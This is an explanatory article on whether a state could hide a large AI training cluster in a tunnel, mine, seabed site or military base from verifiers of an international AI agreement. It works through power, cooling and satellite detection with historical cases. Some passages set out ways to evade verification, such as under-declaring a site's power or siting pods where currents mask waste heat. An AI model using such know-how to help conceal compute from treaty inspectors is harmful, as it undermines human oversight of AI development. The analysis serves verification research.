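# Hiding AI data centers underground and on closed military sites

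## What would have to be hidden, and from whom

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers for training and running artificial intelligence. The largest ones stand in the open, and commercial satellites photograph them regularly. People who want international limits on AI also have to consider that a state could put a data center in a tunnel, a bunker or an old mine, or behind the fence of a military base, so that other states do not learn of it or cannot enter it. Whether this would work depends first on how large the site has to be, and then on who is looking for it.

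### What a training cluster is

An AI model acquires its abilities during training, when computers process a huge amount of text or other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and it runs fastest on AI accelerators, which are chips built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. A training cluster is a set of accelerators wired together to train one model.

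Because accelerators differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, sets the unit at 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

A single chip is far too slow to train a leading AI system. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. One H100, running at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need some 320 years. Engineers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. Each chip computes its share of an adjustment to the model, and the cluster has to combine the shares before the next step can begin. Slow links leave expensive chips idle,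 and the fastest links are short, so the chips sit close together. Under the draft treaty, chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second (faster than internet connections outside data centers), or if their owner networks them to do a job together.

The chips do not all have to be in one building. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center. Methods for training over slow connections are improving, and a state could spread its chips over several small sites if it accepted slower training. The simplest case is still a single hall full of racks.

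Almost all the electricity that enters such a hall leaves it as heat. Resistance in the transistors and wires turns current into heat, and the energy the fans give to the air becomes heat too. An aluminum smelter stores some of its energy in the metal it makes, but a computing cluster has no such product, and the light that carries its results out through a fiber takes a negligible amount of energy. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) therefore has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

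### From chips to megawatts

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or one kilowatt each. Real sites fall on both sides of that ratio. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, runs an estimated 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or 0.85 kilowatts each (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 on 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts each (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*, 2026). The table applies all three ratios.

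| H100-equivalents | Power by the 10 MW rule | At Colossus 2's ratio | At Horinger's ratio | For scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.09 MW | 0.2 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.9 MW | 2 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9 MW | 21 MW | A building of roughly 2,000 square meters |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 85 MW | 210 MW | The largest AI data center of September 2024 |
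| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | 2,100 MW | Slightly smaller than Colossus 2 |

Part of the spread comes from what people count. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's standard server holds eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per accelerator. A hundred thousand actual H100s in such servers can draw about 128 MW, and the network switches and cooling bring the site to something like 150 MW. The correction for cooling and other overheads is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the power of the computing hardware by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. These are peak figures, and a site need not run at its peak.

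The rest of the spread comes from the chips. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors on about 210 MW of server power, and Epoch AI rates it at 278,000 H100-equivalents. Including its share of the server, each processor uses about 1.5 times as much power as an H100 and does 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Designers achieve this by giving more of the silicon to the multiplications that training needs, cutting the energy per operation, and moving data over shorter distances between memory and arithmetic units. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) attributes Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency to US export controls. A fixed power supply supports more computing with each generation of chips, so a verifier can't assume that a site that was harmless when built will stay harmless.

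### The 100 MW example site

Every worked example from here on uses a hypothetical buried cluster, called the 100 MW example site, that draws 100 MW in all and holds very roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That round number slightly overstates the computing power the hider would get. After overheads, 71 to 83 MW reach the computers, enough for 84,000 to 98,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Colossus 2. The same power would support about 65,000 with actual H100s and fewer than 50,000 with Huawei's chips.

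The example site is small next to the largest sites of late 2026. In Epoch AI's November ranking, New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the most power, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 is second by power but has the most computing capacity. The example site has about a tenth of New Carlisle's power and a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It still uses about an eighth as much power as the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. Its 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the record for any data center as recently as September 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The site is also near the lower limit of what the public ranking tries to cover, because data centers under 100 MW are harder to find even when nobody is hiding them.

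### What an agreement would need to know

A hidden cluster matters most where states have made agreements with one another about AI. Such agreements usually start with a declaration regime, which requires the parties to list their facilities or chips so that others can check the list. Arms control has used declarations for a century. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their capital ships and tonnages, and the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites.

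The draft agreement would require each party to hand over a register of its clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Each party would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the coalition's technical body had certified its destruction, since otherwise a party could report working chips as broken and install them elsewhere.

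An inspector can test an entry in the register by visiting the place. Testing whether the register is complete is much harder, because somebody has to find the missing place first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the two tasks: showing that declared uses of computing are what their owners claim, and showing that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for all the work done in known data centers, and also establishing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. About a suspected site the other parties would want to know where it is, how many accelerators it holds, how long they have been running and whether they are training a model or only serving one. (An agreement might also exempt military sites from the register, and then a state would have no need to hide its cluster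 at all.)

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, only chips made before the agreement can be hidden, so the parties have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Tracking every new chip would be hard, but the argument explains why proposals pair the search for sites with control of the chip supply.

No such regime exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).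 Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and neither announcement included a duty to declare data centers.

### How small a site matters

What would have to be hidden depends on the limit an agreement sets, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of several thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, three of which limit the size or speed of a cluster: the draft by Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The conversions below use 990 trillion operations a second per H100 and the 10 MW rule.

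| Limit on a cluster | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Proposal | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 0.016 MW | Scher and colleagues | Declaration and monitoring |
| 10^17 FLOP a second | 100 | 0.1 MW | Miotti and colleagues | License required |
| 10^18 FLOP a second | 1,000 | 1 MW | Aguirre | License required |
| 10^19 FLOP a second | 10,000 | 10 MW | Miotti and colleagues | Prohibited |
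| 10^20 FLOP a second | 100,000 | 100 MW | Aguirre | Prohibited |

The example site sits on the last line. Every other line catches it with room to spare.

The same three proposals also cap the total arithmetic in one training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Miotti and Aguirre both put the prohibition at 10^27, with licensing from 10^25. (A fourth proposal, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, prohibits runs above 10^25 and sets no limit on speed.) Time connects a cap on a run with the size of a site:

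time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which is why they consider 16 a tolerable number to leave unwatched. On the same assumptions, the example site, which is 6,250 times larger, would pass 10^24 in under three hours and 10^27 in about 117 days. A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 in twelve days but would need 32 years to reach 10^27. Under the stricter cap of 10^24 FLOP, a verifier has to worry about a cluster that could fit in the basement of an office block. Under the looser cap of 10^27, even a 10 MW site would take more than three years, so the sites worth looking for are those of tens of megawatts and up.

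A lower threshold is harder to police because there are more places to look. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because finding smaller clusters looked increasingly infeasible, and partly to spare hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of chips. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so an agreement has to lower its limits over time to keep covering that ability. The example site is large compared with these limits, but it is still a fair test because Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

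### Who is looking

Satellites can photograph a site and measure its heat without anyone's permission, and Wasil and colleagues list putting a data center underground among the ways a state might try to defeat them. Arms-control treaties refer to satellites and other remote sensing as national technical means. Other intelligence comes from intercepted communications, spies, customs and financial records, and electricity grid data. Inspectors can count chips and question staff, but only where an agreement or the host lets them in. Insiders, who include people who build, supply, run or live beside the site, may report it or reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues expect the value of reporting and interview programs to depend on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

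## Hidden, hardened and closed sites

A site can be hidden, hardened or closed without being the other two, so a verifier has to consider each property separately. The word "bunker" suggests all three. A site is hidden if the other side does not know about its existence, location, purpose or size. A site is hardened if it can survive an attack that would wreck an ordinary building. A site is closed if the other side knows about it but may not enter.

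Companies that rent out server space in old bunkers advertise it, so their sites are hardened but not hidden. A warehouse full of accelerators behind a furniture company's sign would be hidden, but a single drone could wreck it. An intelligence agency's data center can be closed even if it appears on every public map. Plans for data centers on military bases can also be public. In November 2026, the US Army named nine bases where companies could lease land for power plants and data centers (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

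Some sites have two of the three properties. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, a US military command post under about 600 meters of granite, is hardened and closed but too well known to be hidden. A site can also lose one property and keep another. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow stopped being hidden in 2009, when the United States, Britain and France announced its existence, but it was still hardened by the mountain above it.

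### Existence, location, purpose and size

A state that wants secrecy has to decide whether to hide a data center's existence or only its location. If nobody abroad suspects that the 100 MW example site exists, the host is concealing its existence, and other states have no reason to search one mountain rather than another. But if customs records show 100,000 accelerators entering the country and the chips appear on no register, other states have grounds to think that a cluster exists, although the chips might still be in crates. If there is a cluster, the host is now concealing only its location, and the search has narrowed to places in one country that could support 100 MW.

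An underground data center's purpose can stay secret even after its location is known. Analysts may have weekly satellite photographs of the tunnel entrances and still mistake the site for a mine or a command post. Working out what a known underground facility is for is called characterization. It requires close study of what goes in and out, whereas finding a tunnel requires images of a wide area.

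The host could also declare the data center but understate its size, for example by reporting 9 MW at an old mine and running 100 MW there. The prohibition proposed by Miotti and colleagues starts at about 10 MW, so under-reporting would make a banned cluster look like one that needs only a license. An inspector who visited the declared hall would find a working data center that matched the register, and would have to measure the power supply or look for further halls to discover the rest.

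An agreement that limits computing power depends on knowing a data center's purpose and size, as well as its existence and location. A closed site can conceal its purpose and size even when everyone knows where it is. People who say that a buried data center "would be found" usually mean that others would discover its existence and location.

### Underground data centers in use today

Most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). Pionen, in central Stockholm, is a civil-defense bunker from 1943 under about 30 meters of granite. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof turned it into a data center in 2008 and added waterfalls, greenhouses and a glass conference room above the servers. Its backup generators are engines from German submarines. WikiLeaks once kept servers there, and the street address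 is public.

Swiss Fort Knox, a pair of data centers under the Alps, preserves digital records of culture and science for the long term. Its coordinates are also public. An archive like this is a poor model for a training cluster, because stored data needs little power when nobody is reading it.

Oracle's site in Jerusalem is closer to an ordinary commercial data center. It has 14,000 square meters on four floors, 50 meters below ground, under five levels of parking and a 17-story building (Data Center Dynamics, *Oracle opens Israeli cloud region in Jerusalem*). Oracle opened it publicly in October 2021, and the company's manager in Israel said it could withstand a direct missile hit (Israel Hayom, *Underground, but in the cloud*, 2021).

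Tencent, the Chinese internet company, put part of its Gui'an data center inside a hill about 100 meters high in Guizhou province, joining natural caves to new tunnels. Each of the five entrances is about 15 meters high and has a gate built to China's top civil air-defense standard. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes how the design uses the region's cool air to chill the servers. From a distance, vegetation makes the tunneled part look like any other hillside, but state television has broadcast footage of the construction. Only one-sixth of the 300,000 servers the site can hold are in the caves, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). At 300 to 500 watts each, the range for an ordinary server, those 50,000 servers would draw 15 to 25 MW.

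Lefdal Mine Datacenter, the largest of the group, occupies a former olivine mine in western Norway. The data halls lie 700 meters inside a mountain and 60 meters below sea level. In December 2025 the site had 80 MW in use, with a tenth set aside for the Norwegian government, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Pumps bring in fjord water at about 8°C, which passes through heat exchangers and absorbs heat from a separate loop of fresh water that cools the halls. The main level has twelve exchangers that can each remove 7.5 MW of heat, for a total of 90 MW.

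These sites are less cramped than their reputation suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of roughly 2,000 square meters for 10 MW of accelerators, or 200 square meters per megawatt. Lefdal's halls have up to 800 square meters on each of three floors and supply 10 to 15 MW, so the largest use 160 to 240 square meters per megawatt. The last column of the table applies the 200-square-meter ratio to each site's underground floor area to estimate how many megawatts of accelerators might fit. These estimates do not indicate what is installed.

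| Site | Position | Underground floor area | Power that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen | Under 30 m of granite | 1,100 m² | 5.5 MW |
| Oracle, Jerusalem | 50 m below ground | 14,000 m² | 70 MW |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Inside a hill 100 m high | 30,000 m² | 150 MW |
| Lefdal | 700 m into a mountain | 120,000 m² | 600 MW |

Tencent's tunnels have more than enough floor area for the example site. Electricity and cooling are harder to get than space. Lefdal's chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, said in Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that power supply was the main limit on the mine's growth.

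At 80 MW, Lefdal already uses four-fifths as much power as the example site. The owners plan another 120 MW on a second level and hope to add 200 MW on a third, for a total of 400 MW. Lefdal guarantees that the whole site uses no more than 1.15 times the power of its computers, so 80 MW leaves about 70 MW for computing. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, runs an estimated 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW of computing power at a surface site elsewhere in Norway, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*. At that ratio, Lefdal could run about 84,000. Lefdal's present tenants also use the site for other things. Olivia, the national supercomputer there, has 304 Nvidia accelerators and draws 219 kilowatts, about 0.3 percent of the power in use.

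So engineers can put a cluster of roughly this size underground, and a case for detection shouldn't rest on the difficulty of building one. But Lefdal started with an existing mine beside a fjord 500 meters deep, and it had a public connection to the regional grid. Miller calls underground construction expensive, while Andersson says the mine costs 40 to 50 percent of what an above-ground data center would. Both can be true if the saving comes from using space that miners had already dug.

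### The drone strikes of 2026

Interest in bunkers grew in 2026 because drones began to hit data centers on the surface. On March 1 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and soon afterward a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage and interrupted power, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, and warned customers that recovery would take a long time. Banking, payment and food-delivery services went down. The strikes were possibly the first to target data centers in a war, according to the newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

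The same happened in the war between Russia and Ukraine in the autumn. After Russia struck data centers in Kyiv, Ukraine hit three of the Russian internet company Yandex's six data centers in one week in October, and then one belonging to the Russian bank Sberbank. Replacing Yandex's equipment may take up to six months. Russia's Digital Development Ministry has since approved recommendations to put strategic data centers underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). The ministry also wants data centers to be less visible from the air.

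Two companies, Traysar and Armada, want to bury data centers for the US military. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling rig for underground construction, and Armada makes data center modules that draw up to 10 MW each. They plan to link many buried sites into a network so that no critical work depends on one place. The companies promise computing that will be hidden, protected and still running when surface infrastructure fails, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). Ten of the largest modules would draw as much power as the example site, but scattering them would slow training.

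That promise combines two motives, protection and secrecy, that a verifier needs to separate. Rock and concrete still protect a site after its location becomes known, while secrecy can end with one photograph or one talkative contractor. The two aims overlap when an owner makes a building harder for a drone to target, but camouflage that confuses a drone for a few seconds may not fool an analyst who can compare months of images. The aims also conflict, because blast doors, guards and air defenses draw attention to a hillside.

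An owner who wants only protection often has a cheaper option than digging. In an interview for *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones 2025), Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, recommends storing copies of the data in several places. This works for bank records but does much less for a training cluster, because a backup can't replace destroyed accelerators. Scaling up from Epoch AI's estimate of $1.6 billion for CoreWeave's Norwegian site, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3 billion. The owner of a large cluster in a country at war therefore has a good reason to bury it, and a verifier can't treat burial as a sign of cheating.

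A state that buries its clusters for protection could still declare them. The parties to START I declared their strategic weapons, although those were obvious targets. A state under drone attack might still refuse, since its enemy could use the declared coordinates as a target list. That excuse would be more convincing for unhardened buildings than for a hall under hundreds of meters of rock.

### The argument that others would find it

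Many people think that a large hidden cluster could not stay hidden, and they usually point to its heat or its electricity supply. That is only part of an argument. The whole of it has six premises:

1. Heat must leave. The example site has to release its 100 MW into air, water or the ground.
2. Power must enter. The electricity comes over a line from outside or from generators on the site, and most generators need regular fuel.
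3. Digging shows. Making room underground produces spoil, which is the rock and earth that the diggers remove, and it takes machines, roads and entrances.
4. Sensors or people pick up what remains after the host has tried to conceal all this.
5. Building takes long enough for others to notice, or long enough for the chips to age and spoil the gain.
6. Whoever suspects a site may look inside.

Heat, power and digging can each expose the site, so a host has to deal with all three. An old mine removes most of the digging but none of the heat. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of exposing the site, the host would escape detection only one time in eight. Those odds are made up for illustration, and the independence is doubtful because a well-chosen site may weaken several traces at once. Lefdal's location provided a ready-made cavity, cold water and nearby hydropower, and the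 owners have since put the new transformers inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones.

A warm patch of water helps find a hidden data center only if someone measures it and can tell it apart from the similar patches that many factories leave. False alarms matter as much as misses, and each bunker that an owner builds out of fear of drones adds another innocent site to check.

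The time a verifier has to find a hidden site depends on the agreement's cap on training runs. Under the strictest cap proposed, the example site would exceed the cap within hours, so other states would have to find it before the host switched it on. The loosest cap would give them about four months more. A hidden cluster loses value as its chips age, but it does not become easier to find.

The right to inspect a closed site depends on law and politics, and sensors cannot provide it. The other side may already know where the site is and have a fair estimate of its power use, based on the cooling equipment. It would still not know whether the computers were training a prohibited model or simulating the weather, and the host could refuse to let anyone check.

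## Getting the waste heat out

The 100 MW example site turns 100 million joules of electricity into heat every second, and all of it has to go somewhere. (Generators inside the mountain could more than double the load, because most engines and turbines turn less than half the energy in their fuel into electricity.) Air or water has to carry the heat away, and one formula gives the amount:

flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

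Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one kelvin (K), which equals a change of one degree Celsius. Because the amount of heat to be removed is fixed, reducing the coolant flow means the coolant leaves at a higher temperature.

### Air, water and evaporation

A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and air has a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin. If the air warms by 15 K on its way through the computers, the site needs

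100,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) ≈ 5,500 cubic meters of air a second

At a speed of 10 meters a second, that much air needs an opening of about 550 square meters, which is a round shaft some 26 meters across. The incoming air needs a second opening of about the same size. If the tunnels resist the flow with a pressure of 1,000 pascals, a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, the fans need at least 5.5 MW of power. Letting the air warm by 30 K would halve the fan power and the area of each opening, but the openings would still be far larger than people and trucks require.

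Water is much easier to handle than air, because a cubic meter of it absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat for the same temperature rise. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter and a specific heat of 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin, so with a temperature rise of 10 K the example site needs only 2.4 cubic meters a second. A single pipe 1.2 meters across could carry that at 2 meters a second. With the same rise, Lefdal's 80 MW would need 1.9 cubic meters of fjord water a second.

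A cooling tower draws less water but consumes it through evaporation. Each kilogram that evaporates carries away about 2.45 million joules, so the example site would evaporate 41 kilograms a second, or about 3,500 tonnes a day. A real tower uses somewhat more, because the operator has to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. A river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second carries 3,500 tonnes in 35 seconds, but in a desert, supplying 1.3 million tonnes a year would require a pipeline or a well field.

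### Why the rock cannot absorb it

By volume, a mountain is big enough to absorb the heat. The example site gives off about 3.2 × 10^15 joules a year. Granite absorbs about 2.2 million joules per cubic meter for each kelvin it warms, so a year's heat would warm 72 million cubic meters of it, a cube a little over 400 meters on a side, by 20 K.

But heat spreads through rock very slowly. The distance it travels is roughly

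distance = √(diffusivity × time)

and for granite, with a diffusivity of about 1.2 millionths of a square meter per second, this comes to 6 meters in a year. To put a year's heat into a layer 6 meters deep, the operator would need 12 square kilometers of bare tunnel wall. Lefdal's floor area is 0.12 square kilometers. A site with that much exposed rock would lose about 1 MW into its walls in the first year, and less each year after that as the nearby rock warmed up.

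A verifier with a thermal camera has to look for where the cooling air or water comes out, because heat spreads through rock too slowly for a satellite to detect a hot mountain. Heat from a hall 50 meters down, the depth of Oracle's data center in Jerusalem, would take about 66 years to reach the surface.

For a few hours, a site can store its heat in water instead of releasing it. The example site would pass the strictest proposed cap on a training run in under three hours, and three hours of its heat would warm about 13,000 cubic meters of water, or five Olympic swimming pools, by 20 K. Passing the loosest cap would take the site 117 days and produce over 900 times as much heat. Any cluster that runs for months therefore needs a permanent outlet for its heat.

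### Cooling equipment

The heat outlet is usually the most recognizable part of a data center above ground. Koopmanschap and Barten call cooling infrastructure the key feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings. The outlet may be rows of fans blowing air over coils of warm water, or towers whose vapor condenses into white plumes in cold weather. A buried site can keep its pumps and heat exchangers underground, but the exchangers must still release their heat to outside air or water.

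Soviet planners worried from the start of their nuclear program that waste heat would expose a secret plant. Reactors that make plutonium for bombs give off a lot of heat, and the first design for a plutonium plant in the Urals relied on cooling towers. In November 1945 the program's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to its political chief, Lavrenti Beria, that water in the towers would reach about 80°C and that the steam, especially in winter, would give the plant away. He proposed moving the plant to Lake Kyzyltash, whose water could cool the reactors without towers. Others objected that reconnaissance pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov answered that the district had many lakes of similar shape, and he won approval for the move, as Bukharin recounts in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. By 1961 US intelligence nevertheless listed the site, under the name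 Kyshtym, as one of two major Soviet plutonium centers.

The other center, near Tomsk in Siberia, did have cooling towers, and the CIA used them to estimate how much heat it produced. Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst who worked on the case, describes the method in *Somewhere in Siberia*. U-2 spy planes had photographed six towers under construction in 1957, and Soviet engineering literature showed that similar towers at a coal-fired station in Tomsk each removed 200 to 220 MW of heat. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, the Soviet delegation showed a film about a new atomic power station at an undisclosed place in Siberia. Western scientists who saw it counted anywhere from two to five towers. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four, one of them apparently a spare. Three working towers meant about 600 MW of waste heat for 100 MW of electricity, an efficiency of 14 or 15 percent rather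 than the 22 percent the Soviet delegates had stated.

The towers alone did not show how powerful the reactor was, because the 1957 photographs also showed a channel for discharging water, and the towers would have looked the same whether or not the operators used it. The reactor produced 700 MW if they recirculated the cooling water, or 1,700 MW if they ran hot water into the channel.

The later *History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) lists a Tomsk reactor that fits the film. It started in September 1958, produced 100 MW of electricity and had a closed cooling loop. Its designers rated it at 400 MW of heat, and later upgrades raised it to 1,200 MW. So even the CIA's lower figure was well above the design power, although Lowenhaupt thought the analysis very precise. Cooling equipment shows how much heat it could remove, but the operator may run it below capacity or remove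 more heat by another route. Half of one Tomsk tower would be enough to cool the example site.

### What a thermal satellite can measure

Everything at ordinary temperatures gives off infrared radiation, most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometers, and thermal satellites measure it. Resolution matters because a sensor records one average value for each pixel. The table shows the warmth of the 550-square-meter exhaust from the air-cooled case averaged over the pixels of three kinds of instrument, assuming that the exhaust's visible surfaces are 15 K warmer than the surrounding ground.

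| Instrument | Infrared band | Pixel width | Effect of the exhaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2, from the company SatVu | Mid-wave, 3.7 to 5 micrometers | 3.5 m | About 45 pixels, each 15 K warmer |
| Landsat 8, a US government satellite | Long-wave | 100 m | One pixel, 0.8 K warmer |
| MODIS, a sensor for oceans and weather | Long-wave, with channels near 11 and 12 micrometers | About 1,000 m | One pixel, 0.008 K warmer |

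Landsat's sensor can detect a difference of 0.8 K, but neighboring pixels of forest, bare rock and sunlit roof often differ by more than that, so an analyst would have to notice that one pixel stays slightly warm on both summer and winter nights. On HotSat-2's images, the same exhaust would be an obvious bright shape. But an analyst can't study every hillside in a large country at 3.5 meters, and would need to know where to take the images. Clouds block all three instruments.

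Snow makes the waste heat easier for an analyst to detect. If all the site's heat went into snow, it would melt about 26,000 tonnes a day, enough to clear a quarter of a square kilometer where the cover weighs 100 kilograms per square meter. Most of the heat would escape into the air, so the bare patch would be much smaller, but it would last all winter and an ordinary camera could photograph it.

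The mid-wave band has a drawback for measuring warm water. To find the true temperature of a water surface, a satellite has to correct for moisture in the air above it, which oceanographers do by comparing two long-wave channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification*, point out that HotSat-2 lacks these channels and that sensors with them have much coarser resolution. The correction matters less if an analyst only compares the water upstream and downstream of an outfall, because nearly the same air lies over both.

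### Warm water in rivers, lakes and the sea

The more water the heat mixes into, the less warming there is to detect. In a river of 10 cubic meters a second, the example site would raise the temperature by 2.4 K after full mixing. In a river of 100 cubic meters a second, the rise would be 0.24 K, less than the river's temperature change between morning and afternoon. Before it mixes, the heated water forms a plume that starts 10 K warmer than the river and fades downstream. The larger river may be only 50 meters wide, half a Landsat pixel, so a Landsat image would blend the plume's temperature with that of the banks. About 14 HotSat-2 pixels would fit across the river.

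A lake is worse for the host, because still water keeps the heat until the surface passes it to the air. A water surface loses very roughly 40 watts per square meter for each kelvin it is warmed. A lake of 2.5 square kilometers taking in 100 megawatts of waste heat would settle about 1 K warmer than nearby lakes, and in winter it would freeze later or keep a patch of open water.

The sea is the hardest case for a verifier, and Teague and colleagues have worked it through. They imagined a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed, about 35 meters down, drawing 150 to 200 MW. They then asked how fast the water would have to move to keep the warming under 0.3°C, the lower end of the natural variation in sea-surface temperature that they used as a threshold:

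current = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × width × depth)

If a 200 MW cluster is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through the top 10 meters of water, a current of about 0.17 meters a second is enough to hide the heat from satellites. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, so the paper concludes that satellites would miss the heat in most open coastal waters. By the same formula, a 100 MW cluster needs a current of only 0.08 meters a second.

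Waste heat warms calm water more. With a drift of 0.005 meters a second and 150 MW of heat spread over a width of 300 meters, the calculated rise is 0.68°C if the heat mixes through the full 35 meters of depth. If summer layering confines the heat to 10 meters, the rise is about 2.4°C. Scaled down to the example site, those figures are roughly 0.5 and 1.6°C. The heat would therefore show in sheltered inlets and lakes, even though secret construction might look simplest there.

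These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the threshold may overstate how much heat the host could hide. Natural variation hides a warm patch in a single image, but it changes from one image to the next, while a data center's outfall stays in the same place. Averaging 25 clear and independent images would cut random variation of 0.4°C to 0.08°C. An analyst would then have to rule out steady natural causes, such as shallow water that warms faster in the sun, and would need a reason to examine that stretch of coast.

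Satellites can detect much larger discharges. Earlier research cited by Teague and colleagues used Landsat and other satellites to follow the warm plume from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 km. Younggwang has a capacity of about 5,900 MW of electricity and releases roughly twice that as heat, over a hundred times as much as the example site. It also releases its warm water at the surface and in one place. The visibility of a data center inside a coastal mountain would depend heavily on whether it discharged at the surface, as Younggwang does, or at depth, like the imagined pods.

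### Krasnoyarsk-26

The Soviet Union ran a far hotter installation inside a mountain for half a century. On February 26, 1950, its Council of Ministers ordered an underground plutonium plant beside the Yenisei River in Siberia, according to *MCP* (2025), an anniversary article by Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. The closed city that served the plant went by the postal code name Krasnoyarsk-26. The plant's three reactors lie 250 to 300 meters underground, according to Bellona (2001), a Norwegian environmental group. Diakov writes that the planners put them there to protect them from an American nuclear attack.

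Each reactor was designed to produce 1,450 MW of heat, which the operators later raised to 2,000 MW. At full power the three together produced 6,000 MW, sixty times as much as the example site. Fans in the underground rooms could move about a million cubic meters of air an hour, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That flow, about 280 cubic meters a second, could remove only about 5 MW if the air warmed by 15 K. The Yenisei River had to take nearly all the rest. For at least two of the reactors, operators pumped in river water, passed it once through the core and let it flow back.

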